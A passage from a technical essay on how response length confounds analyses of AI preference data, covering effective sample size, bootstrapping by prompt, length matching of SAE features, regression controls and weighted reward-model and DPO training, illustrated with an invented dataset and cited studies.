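| None | 511 | 1 to 1 | 0 tokens |
| 10 | 747 | 2 to 1 | 16 |
| 5 | 839 | 4 to 1 | 24 |
| 2 | 951 | 10 to 1 | 43 |
| All weights equal | 1,000 | 19 to 1 | 70 |

No balanced weights can give an ESS above 758 in this dataset, so a higher ESS means that some imbalance remains. A lower ESS doesn't guarantee balance, as the cap of 10 shows.

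Capping the weights is less useful in larger datasets. Suppose annotators ignore a feature whose activity rises by 0.2 for every 100 tokens of length. The 16-token gap left by a cap of 10 then creates a false difference of about 0.03. With 1,000 pairs and a standard deviation of 1, the cap lowers the standard error from 0.044 to 0.037, so the total error is about the same with or without it. With 100,000 pairs, the standard errors are ten times smaller but the false difference is still 0.03, so the cap increases the total error. Preference datasets are often that large, so capping suits them less well than it suits a medical study of a few hundred patients.

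A better option is to reduce the weight on both outcomes together. If the ten longer losers keep their capped weight of 10, the researcher can halve the weights of the 190 longer winners at the same gap. Both sides then have a total weight of 100, the lengths balance again, and the ESS is 693. Pairs with a gap of 300 tokens now count half as much in the average relative to other pairs, and the researcher should report this.

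Limiting the design effect is another common safeguard. The package that Sarig and colleagues describe can try several strengths of regularization, which simplifies the propensity model's fit, and choose the one that most improves balance while keeping the design effect below a limit such as 2. The uncapped weights in the invented dataset would meet that limit, even though ten pairs hold a tenth of the total weight.

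### What the formula leaves out

A high ESS does not show that lengths are balanced. The original 1,000 pairs have an ESS of 1,000, yet their chosen responses are 70 tokens longer on average than the rejected ones. A complete lack of overlap can also raise the ESS. In the variant of the dataset where the longer response won all 200 pairs with a gap of 300 tokens, the inverse-probability ESS rises from 511 to 848, although the weights no longer balance the lengths.

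The simulated survey has the same problem in a milder form. Its respondents had an average happiness score of 48.6, compared with 56.3 in the population. Weighting raised their average to 53.4, with a confidence interval from 52.2 to 54.6. The interval is narrow but excludes the population average because the weights left some imbalance in age, gender and income.

The formula also gives the same answer whatever the researcher measures, although precision depends on the measurement. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018) make this objection in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* for importance sampling, which draws samples from one distribution and weights them to represent another. They trace the formula through a chain of approximations that removes its dependence on the function being averaged, even though the same weights can work well for one function and very badly for another.

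Kish's formula can easily misstate the effective sample size (ESS) of preference data because many features vary more in long responses. Suppose a feature's differences between chosen and rejected responses have the same average at every length gap, but their standard deviation is 1 at gaps of 20 and 100 tokens and 3 at 300 tokens. The inverse-probability-weighted average is then only as precise as an average from about 250 equally weighted pairs with the same mix of gaps. If the standard deviation at 300 tokens is 0.3 instead, the equivalent number of pairs is about 820. Kish's formula gives 511 in both cases because it uses only the weights. A single ESS is therefore unlikely to describe every feature in a comparison of thousands of SAE features.

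Elvira and colleagues conclude that the effective sample size formula is hard to defend even as a reasonable approximation. That seems too harsh here, because the formula is exact when the weights are fixed and the measurements are uncorrelated with equal variance. It is also a quick way to spot weighting that relies on a few pairs. But their criticism rules out using it as the only source of error bars.

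If training code doesn't accept weights, a developer might resample the dataset by drawing pairs at random in proportion to their weights. Every drawn pair then has a weight of 1, so the formula gives the new dataset full ESS, even if it consists of one item copied many times. In 1,000 draws from the invented dataset under inverse-probability weights, each of the ten rare pairs would appear about ten times. The developer should calculate the ESS from the original weights.

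Several pairs from one prompt cause similar trouble without any resampling. If an annotator ranks four responses to a prompt, the ranking yields six preference pairs, and each response appears in three of them. When each prompt contributes m pairs and measurements from the same prompt have correlation ρ, the variance grows by a factor of about

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

With six pairs per prompt and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 2.5. An ESS of 511 would then shrink to about 200.

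### Bootstrapping by prompt

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by repeating the analysis on random resamples of the data. It can account for clustering by prompt, for measurements that vary with length and for errors in the estimated weights. Mackay, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Score Weighting to Ensure Balance in Key Subgroups or Strata*, recommend either the bootstrap or robust standard errors, since Kish's formula treats the weights as fixed even when a researcher has estimated them. For preference pairs, the procedure is:

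1. Draw prompts at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original data, and include every pair that belongs to each drawn prompt.
2. Estimate the propensity scores again on this resample and calculate new weights.
3. Calculate the weighted average difference for each feature of interest.
4. Repeat about 1,000 times. The standard deviation of the results is the standard error.

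Reusing the original weights in each resample, instead of estimating the scores again, can distort the standard error. A resample might contain 13 longer losers at a gap of 300 tokens instead of 10. If each kept its original weight of 20, their total weight would be 260, compared with about 200 for the longer winners, and the lengths would no longer balance. Estimating the scores again lowers each weight to about 16 and restores the balance. The ESS also needs to be recalculated when the weights change, and *Weighted Extensions of the Kolmogorov-Smirnov, Cramer-von Mises, and Anderson-Darling Tests* (2026) does this in every resample.

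In some resamples, a sparse bin may contain no pairs in which the longer response lost. If the bin has only three such pairs in the original data, all from different prompts, this happens in about 5% of resamples. The researcher should count these resamples and merge the bin with a neighboring one if they are common, because a standard error computed with them mixes balanced and unbalanced estimates.

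### What to report

Anyone who publishes a weighted comparison should report at least:

- the ESS, both overall and separately for the pairs that the longer response won and lost
- the largest weight, as a multiple of the average weight
- the share of the total weight held by the 1% of pairs with the largest weights
- the length balance before and after weighting

The separate figures show which side limits the precision. In the invented dataset, they are:

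| Weights | ESS, longer response won (690 pairs) | ESS, longer response lost (310 pairs) | Largest weight ÷ average | Share held by top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse-probability | 658 | 158 | 10 | 10% |
| Matching | 458 | 310 | 1.6 | 1.6% |
| Overlap | 511 | 301 | 2.5 | 2.5% |

The inverse-probability weights barely reduce the larger group's effective sample size (ESS) but halve the smaller group's. The two group ESSs add up to 816, above the overall ESS of 511. *Sensitivity of weighted least squares estimators to omitted variables* (2025) discusses this mismatch and suggests rescaling the weights in each group so that the group ESSs add up to the overall ESS. This is harmless when a researcher only compares two group averages, but it would make pair-level weights unsuitable for training, because the pairs that the longer response won would get 81% of the total weight instead of the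 50% that balance requires.

If the data contain several types of prompt, the report should give the ESS and the balance for each. Mackay and colleagues suggest fitting a separate propensity model to each subgroup. The report should also state any cap on the weights and how many pairs it affected.

Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, provide a good model for reporting weights, although their weights are unrelated to length. To test whether a language model's written reasoning reflects how it reaches its answers, they changed an intermediate value in an arithmetic task and checked whether the model's answer changed accordingly. It did in 50.7% of 1,000 tasks, but in 58.1% of the 515 tasks that the model had originally solved. To see whether weighting the solved tasks would recover the figure for all tasks, they weighted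 each one by the inverse of the estimated probability of solving a task with that number of operations.

They report an ESS of 472 and weights with a mean of 1.95, a median of 1.66 and a maximum of 3.83, and say they did not cap the weights. They give the propensity model's coefficients and the results of a second model, and they bootstrap other estimates in the study by resampling whole tasks. The remaining items on the list can be calculated from their published counts. The top 1% of solved tasks hold about 1.9% of the weight. Solved tasks average 4.2 operations before weighting and 5.0 after, close to the average of 4.95 for all tasks.

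The weights do well on these measures, keeping 92% of the sample size without letting a small group of tasks dominate. But they removed only 23% of the difference between solved tasks and all tasks, giving a weighted figure of 56.4%. The second model, which estimates the probability separately for each number of operations, removed 34%. Pan and Pan could see this shortfall because they had tested all 1,000 tasks. A researcher who weights preference pairs by length usually can't make this check, and the ESS can be high even if the chosen and rejected responses still differ in formatting or topic.

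## Comparing model internals with and without length matching

A language model produces a separate list of activations for every token. To compare chosen with rejected responses, a researcher has to reduce each response to one number per feature. There are several ways to do this, and response length affects each one differently.

### How length affects each summary

The table assumes a feature that fires at the same rate throughout every response, whether or not the response is any good.

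| Summary over a response | Effect of a longer response |
|---|---|
| Sum of activity | Rises in proportion to length |
| Maximum | Rises, but more and more slowly |
| Mean, or share of tokens on which the feature fires | Same on average, but less noisy |
| Whether that share passes a threshold | Rises or falls, depending on the firing rate |
| Activity on the last token | None directly |

The maximum rises because a longer response gives the feature more chances to fire. If a feature fires on 1 token in 1,000, the probability that it fires at least once in n tokens is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is 33% for 400 tokens and 22% for 250. If every pair has one 400-token response and one 250-token response, and the longer one wins 70% of the time, the feature appears in 29.7% of chosen responses and 25.4% of rejected ones. In a dataset of 100,000 pairs, this difference is more than 20 standard errors from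 zero, even though annotators ignored the feature.

Thresholds are harder to predict. Suppose a researcher counts a feature as present if it fires on more than 1% of a response's tokens.

| Firing rate | Present in 50-token responses | Present in 400-token responses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% of tokens | 22% | 5% |
| 2% of tokens | 64% | 90% |

If a feature must fire on a minimum share of tokens to count as present, one firing is enough in a 50-token response, while a 400-token response needs five. A feature whose average firing rate is below that threshold can pass only by chance, which is more likely in a short response. A feature whose average rate is above the threshold passes more reliably in a long response. If longer responses usually win, annotators will seem to dislike the first feature and like the second. A researcher therefore can't correct for length by assuming that it pushes every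 feature in the same direction.

The mean avoids both problems when the firing rate is constant, but many features fire only in particular places. If a greeting activates a feature on five tokens, the feature is active on 5% of the tokens in a 100-token response and 1.25% in a 400-token one. If chosen responses are longer, they will seem less friendly even when every response opens with the same greeting. Features for content that appears late in long answers, such as the caveats discussed earlier, have the opposite problem. Means are also noisier in short responses, so a researcher who labels a feature by reading the responses with the highest means will mostly read short ones.

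Measuring activations only at the last token gives one measurement per response. But the model has processed the whole response by then, so those activations can carry information about its length. Long responses also tend to end differently from short ones.

There is some evidence that SAE feature activations vary with response length even when they are not summed over tokens. *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* (2025) compared activations from individual reasoning steps in responses of under 1,000 tokens and over 8,000. The features most active in long responses formed a different cluster from those most active in short ones. The separation was weak in early layers and stronger from the middle layers onward, so a result at one layer may not hold at another. Harder problems probably led to longer responses, so the clusters may reflect difficulty as much as length. Either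 way, dividing by the number of tokens would not make the two groups comparable.

*Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) measures the root mean square difference between a reward model's neuron activations on the chosen and rejected responses. This measure ignores the direction of the difference. The values were 0.0026 for models trained on helpfulness, 0.0082 for models trained on harmlessness and 0.0023 for models trained on both. The paper concludes that mostly the same neurons process chosen and rejected responses.

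Swapping the preference labels would leave these squared differences unchanged, because squaring removes the sign. They therefore measure how much two responses to a prompt differ, including any effect of their lengths. Weighting the pairs so that the longer response wins half the time can't remove that effect, because squared differences are never negative and so can't cancel between pairs. The researcher would have to use pairs of nearly equal length or cut the responses to the same length.

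### Subtracting a dataset-wide baseline

*Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for finding the features that a preference dataset rewards, so that developers can predict what DPO will teach a model. The paper applies the method to Dolci, the preference data for Olmo 3, using an SAE trained on Llama-3.1-8B activations.

For each pair i and feature g, they compare how often the feature fires on the chosen response, c, and on the rejected one, r, with a small threshold τ:

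$$b_{i,g} = \mathbf{1}\{c_{i,g} > \tau\} - \mathbf{1}\{r_{i,g} > \tau\}$$

The result is 1 if the feature passes the threshold only in the chosen response, −1 if it does so only in the rejected one, and 0 otherwise. They average b over a group of related features to get a score u for the pair. They also sort the pairs into clusters according to which features appear in the two responses together, ignoring which side they appear on. For each cluster, they then compute

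$$\Delta = \text{mean of } u \text{ inside the cluster} - \text{mean of } u \text{ outside it}$$

Bhalla and colleagues give length as a reason for subtracting the outside average. Chosen responses may activate many features more often just because they are longer, and the subtraction is meant to remove this dataset-wide effect.

Whether it does depends on the length gaps. Suppose each 100 tokens of length gap adds 0.02 to u, and chosen responses outside a cluster are 60 tokens longer on average. Length then adds 0.012 to the outside average. If the gap inside the cluster is also 60 tokens, the subtraction removes the effect completely. If the cluster contains requests for stories and the gap is 300 tokens, length adds 0.06 inside and the subtraction leaves 0.048. In a cluster where short refusals usually win and the average gap is −100 tokens, it leaves −0.032. A feature that annotators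 ignored would seem rewarded in stories and punished in refusals. In general, if length adds k to u per token of gap, the result is

$$\Delta = (t_{\text{in}} - t_{\text{out}}) + k\,(G_{\text{in}} - G_{\text{out}})$$

where t is the difference that has nothing to do with length and G is the average length gap.

Length gaps probably vary between clusters in Dolci. The Olmo 3 developers limited the gaps to 100 tokens in chat data but not in subjects such as math, so clusters that follow subject matter may have different gaps. Even if the gaps were equal, the effect of length might still differ between clusters, because the threshold makes that effect depend on how often the feature fires, which can also vary by cluster.

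Bhalla and colleagues keep only results that have the same sign in two random halves of the data. This removes chance findings, but a leftover length effect would appear in both halves. A better check is to report each cluster's average length gap next to its result and compare the cluster with pairs outside it that match on both lengths.

The subtraction also removes any preference that is equally strong in every cluster. If annotators like numbered lists to the same degree in all clusters, Δ is zero for lists. The method is therefore suited to finding where a preference is unusually strong, which is how Bhalla and colleagues use it.

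The predictions were tested by sampling responses to Dolci prompts from the model before and after DPO and measuring how the features changed. The predicted and observed changes had an R² of 0.9, so a straight line fitted to the predictions accounts for 90% of the variation in the observed changes. A second version of the method, which starts from types of prompt and takes the maximum of each feature over the response, reached an R² of 0.58.

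An R² of 0.9 is impressive for a prediction made before training, but length may account for part of it. If training on the data makes the model write longer responses, features that are common in long responses will rise in both the prediction and the outcome. Such a prediction is still correct about what training will do. But to learn what annotators liked, a researcher would have to compare responses of equal length from before and after DPO. The model's behavior is more convincing evidence of what they liked. The features suggested that Dolci rewards compliance with unsafe requests, and the model did score lower on safety after DPO.

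### Holding length constant in a regression

Regression can adjust each feature's effect for the length gap without discarding or weighting pairs. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) trains a small SAE on the difference between the text embeddings of responses A and B. An embedding is a list of numbers that a separate model produces to represent a text's meaning. Each of the SAE's 32 features therefore describes a way two responses can differ. A positive value means A has more of the property, and a negative value means B does.

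To estimate how a feature affects the verdict, they drop the pairs in which it is zero and fit

$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta D + \gamma x)$$

where D is 1 if the feature is positive and 0 if it is negative, and x is the difference in word count. The length-controlled change in win rate is then

$$\Delta_{\text{win}} = \text{average of } \big[\sigma(\alpha + \beta + \gamma x) - \sigma(\alpha + \gamma x)\big]$$

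over those pairs. For each pair, this compares A's predicted chance of winning with the feature positive and negative, while the word counts stay the same.

With length held constant, headings, lists and bold text raised the win rate by 19 points in data from LMArena, a site where users vote between two models' answers, and refusals lowered it by 31 points. Refusals are usually much shorter than the answers they compete with, so few pairs match a refusal with an answer of the same length. The estimate for refusals therefore depends on the assumption that the log-odds of winning change linearly with word count. The estimate for formatting is probably more reliable, since formatted and unformatted answers of similar length are easier to find.

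Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, use the same measure to compare people with judge models on 27,734 pairs. They write in the main text that the regression holds other features constant, but the formula in their appendix controls only for length. If two features tend to appear together, the regression can still attribute the effect of either one to the other.

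They also analyzed Reddit comments about academic life, where many of the features were proxies for wordiness and formality. They report that people preferred shorter, more informal comments, while GPT-5.1 preferred longer, more formal ones. I would treat this contrast with caution because people and GPT-5.1 agreed on only about 30% of the pairs, well below the 50% expected by chance. Opposite preferences could explain the low agreement, but so could accidentally swapped labels.

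Neither study reports any feature's effect both with and without the length control, so there is no published list of features whose effects shrank, vanished or reversed. Movva and colleagues say only that "length-like" features emerge as preferences without the control. The appendix they cite for this tests whether the features depend on the embedding model and the random seed, and doesn't report any effects estimated without the length control.

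The comparison should use the change in win rate rather than the logistic regression coefficient β, because β can grow when length is added to the regression even if length is unrelated to the feature. Suppose a feature adds 1 to the log-odds of winning, and length independently adds or subtracts 2 with equal probability. Then β is 0.45 without length in the regression and 1.0 with it, but the change in win rate is 11 points in both cases.

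### Running a matched comparison

A literature search found no study that compares the same features, directions or probes on preference pairs before and after length matching, although one may exist. The closest is *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026), which compares a model's activations on math problems and factual questions. Prompt length alone predicted the type of prompt very well. Strict length matching made the lengths almost identical but left only 20 examples. If there were ten of each type, a standardized difference between them would have a standard error of about 0.45, so only very large differences would be distinguishable from noise.

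For preference pairs, a researcher can make the comparison as follows:

1. Choose the layer, the summary and the features before looking at any results.
2. Run the model once on every response and store the activations, so that both analyses use the same numbers.
3. Calculate the chosen-minus-rejected difference within each pair and average it over the original data.
4. Match or weight the pairs on both lengths, then check that the lengths balance.
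5. Repeat step 3 on the balanced data without changing anything else.
6. Resample whole prompts, repeat steps 3 to 5 each time, and calculate a confidence interval for the change between the two averages.

The last step matters because the two analyses share many pairs, so their separate confidence intervals can overlap even when the change between them is clearly different from zero.

This is enough for the averages of individual features. Many researchers also compute a mean-difference direction, the vector of average activations on chosen responses minus the same vector for rejected ones. They use it to score new responses or add it to a model's activations to change the model's behavior. If length affects activations, a direction computed without length matching points partly toward whatever long responses have in common.

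A researcher can compare the matched and unmatched directions by their cosine, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Noise alone lowers the cosine considerably. Suppose a direction has 4,096 coordinates and a true norm of 1, and each coordinate has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 per pair. The direction computed from a random 2,000 of 10,000 pairs then has an expected cosine of about 0.68 with the direction computed from all 10,000. If matching had kept 2,000 pairs, a cosine of 0.68 between the matched and unmatched directions would be no evidence of a length effect. Real activations are correlated, so the researcher should estimate the baseline by drawing random subsamples.

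Testing both the length-matched and unmatched directions on the same new pairs, balanced for length, is more informative. If the unmatched direction separates chosen from rejected responses in the original data but not in the balanced pairs, it mostly reflected length. The researcher can also check how strongly each direction's scores correlate with length among responses to the same prompt.

A probe is a classifier trained on activations to predict a label, here which response was chosen. Both probes should again be tested on the same pairs, which should share no prompts with the training pairs. If the longer response was chosen in 69% of the original pairs, a probe that has learned only length scores 69% on those pairs and 50% on balanced pairs. A probe trained on balanced pairs may also score lower because it had less data, so it is useful to compare it with a third probe trained on an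 equally large random sample of the original pairs.

Very small matched samples are useless for training a probe. With 20 examples and thousands of activations, a linear probe can nearly always separate the training labels perfectly, even if they are random.

Adjusting a probe's scores does not adjust the direction that produces them. In *Detection ≠ Reliable Control*, Jisun (2026) looked in three language models for directions that correspond to two kinds of empathy, recognition (showing an understanding of someone's experience) and resonance (responding with feeling). Before adjustment, the directions separated high-empathy from low-empathy texts by 1.33 to 2.32 standard deviations. After regression removed the part of the scores that the surface text could predict, the average separations ranged from 0.67 to 1.10. But the experiments that changed the models' behavior still used the original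 directions, so Jisun doesn't claim to have removed the confounding from them. Likewise, removing the effect of length from a probe's scores doesn't remove it from the direction.

### Separating length from population and precision

A result can change after matching because the two responses in each pair no longer differ in length, the remaining pairs are of a different kind, or there is less data. The discussion of weights used an invented dataset of 1,000 pairs with length gaps of 20, 100 and 300 tokens, which can also illustrate how to tell the first two reasons apart.

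As in the earlier example, suppose that chosen responses exceed rejected ones of equal length on a feature by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6 at the three gaps. Suppose also that the feature rises by 0.2 for every 100 additional tokens.

| Weight on each pair | Average difference |
|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.37 |
| e(1 − e), whichever response won | 0.21 |
| Overlap weights | 0.15 |

The second row gives each length gap the same total weight as overlap weighting does, but the longer response still wins more often. The drop from 0.37 to 0.21 therefore comes from the change in population, and only the drop from 0.21 to 0.15 comes from balancing length. A researcher who compared only the first and last rows would attribute the full 0.22-point drop to length.

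The order of the steps affects this split. Inverse-probability weights balance the lengths while keeping the original mix of gaps, and they give 0.23. By that measure, length contributed 0.14 in the original data, and the change in population accounts for the other 0.08. Both answers are valid because length matters more in a dataset with more large gaps, so the researcher should say which population the answer describes.

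Matching can also change the population in ways unrelated to length gaps. Movva and colleagues found that flippant jokes helped responses win on Reddit and LMArena but hurt them in HH-RLHF, with length held constant in each dataset. If these sources were pooled and matching discarded most of the Reddit pairs, the effect of jokes could reverse even if length had no influence on it. Keeping the mix of sources the same before and after matching prevents this.

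To test for lost precision, the researcher can draw random subsamples of the original data, each with as many pairs as the effective sample size (ESS) of the balanced data. Overlap weights give an ESS of 758 here. A feature with an average difference of 0.07 and a standard deviation of 1 is 2.2 standard errors from zero in 1,000 pairs but only 1.9 in 758. It would usually lose significance at the 5% level even if matching had not reduced the difference. Similarly, if the top 50 features after matching include 30 of the original top 50, that is little evidence of a length effect when the top 50 in random subsamples include only 32.

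Researchers can see the effect of length directly if they group pairs into bins by length gap. In each bin, they plot the average chosen-minus-rejected difference separately for pairs the longer response won and pairs it lost.

| Length gap | Longer response won | Longer response lost | Half the sum | Half the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 100 tokens | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
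| 300 tokens | 1.20 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Half the sum of the two plotted values is the difference between chosen and rejected responses at equal length, and half the difference between the values is the effect of length. The values would be equal and opposite if only length mattered, and the same if length didn't matter. These formulas assume that, apart from the effect of length, the feature differs equally between chosen and rejected responses in both groups of pairs. This may not hold when the length gap is large, because a long response that loses may have an unusual defect, such as endless repetition.

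The researcher can also truncate both responses in a pair to the length of the shorter one and recalculate the summary. In most language models, the activations on a token depend only on the text up to that token, so the researcher doesn't need to rerun the model. Truncation keeps every pair, so the population doesn't change.

Truncation takes away the longer response's extra chances to activate a feature. For the feature that fires on 1 token in 1,000, cutting the 400-token responses to 250 tokens makes it appear in 22% of both chosen and rejected responses. Some signs of length remain, because a long answer may start with an outline or a promise of several steps. Truncation also discards the end of the longer response. If annotators chose a response for its closing advice, a comparison of the truncated texts will miss the reason.

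### Interpreting the change

When a difference disappears after matching, this suggests that length explains it, but only if the matched estimate is precise. If the original difference was 0.15, a matched estimate of 0.01 with a confidence interval from −0.02 to 0.04 rules out a difference that large, while an interval from −0.2 to 0.22 is too wide to do so. Even a precise estimate of zero may not mean that annotators ignored the feature, since the feature could have made responses win by making them longer, in which case length would be a mediator.

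A smaller difference usually has several causes, which the weighted comparison above can separate. The remaining part is an association at equal length, which may still come from formatting or another property that differs between chosen and rejected responses.

If matching doesn't change the difference in a feature, the feature may have little to do with length, or the original data may have had little imbalance to remove. In HH-RLHF, the average length gap is so small that matching could hardly change a large difference in a feature that rises linearly with length. An unchanged result can also mean that the matching failed, which the balance measures will show. For example, it may have closed the average gap but left very long responses on one side.

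Length matching can increase the difference between chosen and rejected responses if length was masking part of it. For example, a greeting feature has lower mean activity in longer responses because the greeting makes up less of the text. If annotators like greetings and chosen responses are longer, the difference will grow after matching. But it will also grow if matching keeps the types of prompt where the preference is strongest. The e(1 − e) weights help to detect this when those prompts have different length gaps from the others.

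Length matching reverses the sign of a difference if length pushes the difference in the opposite direction from the preference, and by more. Suppose annotators dislike caveats, so that chosen responses have 0.05 less caveat activity than rejected ones of equal length. If each 100 tokens adds 0.2 and chosen responses are 70 tokens longer on average, length adds 0.14. Chosen responses then have 0.09 more caveat activity in the original data, and 0.05 less after matching.

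Matching can also create a reversal through collider bias, which made padding look harmful in the earlier example even though the annotator ignored it. Reversals are therefore worth testing directly, for example by adding or removing the caveats in a few hundred responses and collecting new judgments.

### When an intervention changes the length

In one case from Jisun's study of empathy, adjusting for length enlarged an effect at first but not later. The case concerns scores of a model's outputs, not averages of its activations, but the same problem arises when researchers test whether a direction found in preference data affects behavior.

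Jisun removed the recognition direction from Gemma-2-9b's activations at every layer and token while the model answered 50 prompts. As a baseline, the model also answered each prompt five times, with a different random direction removed each time. The answers shrank from an average of 100 words to 66. GPT-4o scored the answers for recognition from 1 to 7, and a trained classifier scored them from 0 to 2.

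| What the regression holds constant | Change in GPT-4o's score | Change in classifier's score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.404 | −0.199 |
| Length | −0.173 | −0.292 |
| Length and prompt | −0.133 | −0.193 |

GPT-4o's scores were about 0.0067 points higher per extra word. Removing 34 words would therefore lower the score by about 0.23 points, which is the difference between the first two rows. When the prompt is also held constant, the remaining drop is no longer distinguishable from zero.

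The classifier gave lower scores to longer answers, by about 0.003 per word. Shortening the answers therefore raised its scores by about 0.10 and offset part of the drop, so adjusting for length made the estimated drop larger. But this adjustment relied partly on comparing answers to different prompts. When the regression compared only answers to the same prompt, the estimate returned to −0.193, with a 95% interval from −0.35 to −0.03. The larger estimate is therefore weak evidence that length was hiding a bigger effect, especially since the relation between length and score was not statistically significant and the classifier processes only the first 64 tokens of an answer.

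Length is a possible mediator here, because the intervention made the answers shorter. It can't be a confounder, because it didn't influence which direction Jisun removed. The unadjusted −0.199 is the total effect on the classifier's score, so it is the relevant number for what the intervention does. The adjusted figure estimates how much recognition the answers lost beyond what their shorter length would explain. It is harder to trust, because removing the direction may also have made the answers less specific, which could affect both length and score.

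The intervention shortened almost every answer, so hardly any prompts allow a comparison at equal length. When Jisun averaged the five baseline answers for each prompt and adjusted for the difference in length, the estimate was −0.22 but no longer significant (p = 0.06). Asking the model for answers of a fixed length in both conditions would provide these comparisons, but it might also change how much empathy the answers express.

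## Training on balanced or weighted pairs

Developers can apply the same weights during training to balance the data, but the reward model may still favor long responses, or it may learn to penalize length that annotators didn't mind.

### The weighted losses

The weighted loss given earlier for reward models also works for DPO. Each pair contributes −w log σ(m), where w is its weight and the margin m is the chosen response's lead over the rejected one. For a reward model, m is the difference between the two scores. For DPO, it is

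$$m_i = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_{c,i}\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{c,i}\mid x_i)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_{r,i}\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{r,i}\mid x_i)}$$

Training raises each pair's margin m with a strength of w(1 − σ(m)), where w is the pair's weight and 1 − σ(m) is the probability the model assigns to the wrong response being preferred. A pair therefore has more influence on training if its weight is large or the model ranks it wrongly, and both tend to be true of the rare pairs in which a much longer response lost.

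In the invented dataset of 1,000 pairs, the longer response won 190 of the 200 pairs with a gap of 300 tokens. A reward model that has learned this gives the longer response a 95% chance of winning. Under inverse-probability weights, each of the 10 pairs the longer response lost pulls the model toward the shorter response with a strength of 20 × 0.95 = 19, and each of the 190 it won pulls the other way with a strength of about 0.05. The totals are 190 against 10, so training shrinks the longer response's lead. Both totals reach 100 once the model gives the two responses the same chance.

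### Large weights in small batches

Training code computes the loss on a small batch of pairs at a time. It can divide the weighted sum of losses by the batch's total weight or by a constant, such as the batch size times the average weight in the dataset. Dividing by the batch total keeps the training steps similar in size, but it reduces the effect of large weights. In a batch of one pair, the weight cancels out. The ten rare pairs in the invented dataset should have 10% of the influence, but dividing by the batch total gives them about 9% with random batches of 64 and about 5% with batches of 8.

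A constant divisor avoids this problem but makes training less steady. About half of batches of 64 contain none of the ten rare pairs, but when a batch contains two, they carry roughly a quarter of its weight. Gradient clipping, which scales down any gradient above a set size, would then reduce the effect of the large weights again.

Weighted sampling, the resampling described earlier, avoids these jumps because every drawn pair counts equally. But among pairs with a length gap of 300 tokens, 1,000 draws would miss about 59% of those the longer response won. They would also include about ten copies of each rare pair, which the model would have a good chance of memorizing. With matching weights, a developer can instead keep each pair with a probability equal to its weight and select again for each pass through the data.

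### What weighting does to the ideal score

Suppose a reward model has unlimited data and can represent any score. For a given pair, let p be the probability that annotators prefer the longer response, given both texts. The propensity score e depends only on the two lengths. On unweighted data, the best lead for the longer response is ln(p/(1 − p)). Weighting multiplies its wins by 1/e and its losses by 1/(1 − e), which changes the best lead to

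$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} \;-\; \ln\frac{e}{1-e}$$

Matching and overlap weights give the same result, because they scale wins and losses at the same lengths by the same factor. In the ideal case, weighting therefore subtracts a length term from the score. A developer could do the same without large weights by adding ln(e/(1 − e)) to the longer response's score during training and omitting it afterwards.

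Whether this is the right amount to subtract depends on why longer responses win. With e = 0.75 at a gap of 100 tokens, the length term is ln 3, or 1.10 points. If annotators reward length for its own sake, subtracting those points leaves a score for quality. But annotators may ignore length, and longer responses may win because they usually contain more information. In that case, if two responses contained the same information and one was padded by 100 tokens, annotators would split evenly, so p would be 0.5, but the weighted model would give the shorter response a 75% chance of winning.

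This overcorrection is the training counterpart of the collider bias described earlier, and it seems to happen in practice. *One Bias After Another* (2026), a study of several biases in reward models, cites work from 2025 reporting that methods for removing length bias often overcorrect and hurt later performance.

### Results after balancing

Singhal and colleagues trained reward models on their three datasets before and after subsampling within bins of the length gap. The correlations below are between score and length among eight responses to the same prompt.

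| Dataset | Accuracy, original data | Accuracy, balanced data | Correlation, original data | Correlation, balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-labelled answers | 61.5% | 52.6% | 0.72 | −0.13 |
| Stack Exchange | 70% | 61.9% | 0.55 | −0.09 |
| RLCD | 80% | 73.1% | 0.67 | 0.62 |

On the human-labelled data, balancing removed the reward model's correlation with length but left its accuracy barely better than chance. Some loss of accuracy is expected if the test pairs have the original imbalance, because always picking the longer response is right 55.7% of the time in this dataset. Still, the model apparently learned little from these pairs besides length. The Stack Exchange result is more encouraging, since accuracy stayed well above chance with almost no correlation with length. On RLCD, balancing hardly changed the correlation.

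Singhal and colleagues then ran reinforcement learning with the balanced reward models. On Stack Exchange, the language model's answers averaged 148 tokens, compared with 257 under the ordinary reward model and 203 before reinforcement learning. Language models acting as judges preferred the shorter answers to those produced under the ordinary reward model in 57% of comparisons. This result is more convincing because such judges may themselves favor length. On RLCD, answers shrank only from 94 tokens to 82, and they won 44% of comparisons. The study includes no such result for the human-labelled data.

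The researchers also added pairs in which a rejected response to the right prompt was preferred to a chosen response to a different prompt. Correlations fell to between 0.35 and 0.43 across the three datasets, while accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly. The researchers did not design this change to target length. But the preferred responses in the added pairs were originally rejected ones, which tend to be shorter, so the change probably also offset some of the original imbalance.

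### Why a preference for length can survive

After subsampling, the length gap no longer predicts which response is preferred, but other cues still can. If the deliberately unhelpful responses in RLCD tend to be curt or vague, the reward model can learn to penalize those traits at every length gap. When it later scores new responses, the curt ones will usually also be short, so its scores will still correlate with length. That correlation is reasonable if it comes from rewarding useful detail, which takes space, but it may be a bias if it comes from rewarding headings.

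A model may also favor length before it is trained on any preference pairs. A reward model usually starts as a language model, and its initial scores may depend on length. Balanced pairs push against this preference, but a short training run may not remove it. The problem is more persistent in DPO because the loss measures changes relative to a reference model. If the reference model produces long answers and the pairs are neutral about length, the loss does not push the trained model toward shorter ones.

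Reward models may also rely on length because it is easy to learn. Singhal and colleagues suspect that a small set of easy pairs disproportionately affects training, which would leave reward models vulnerable to simple cues even after balancing.

### Whether weights fade during training

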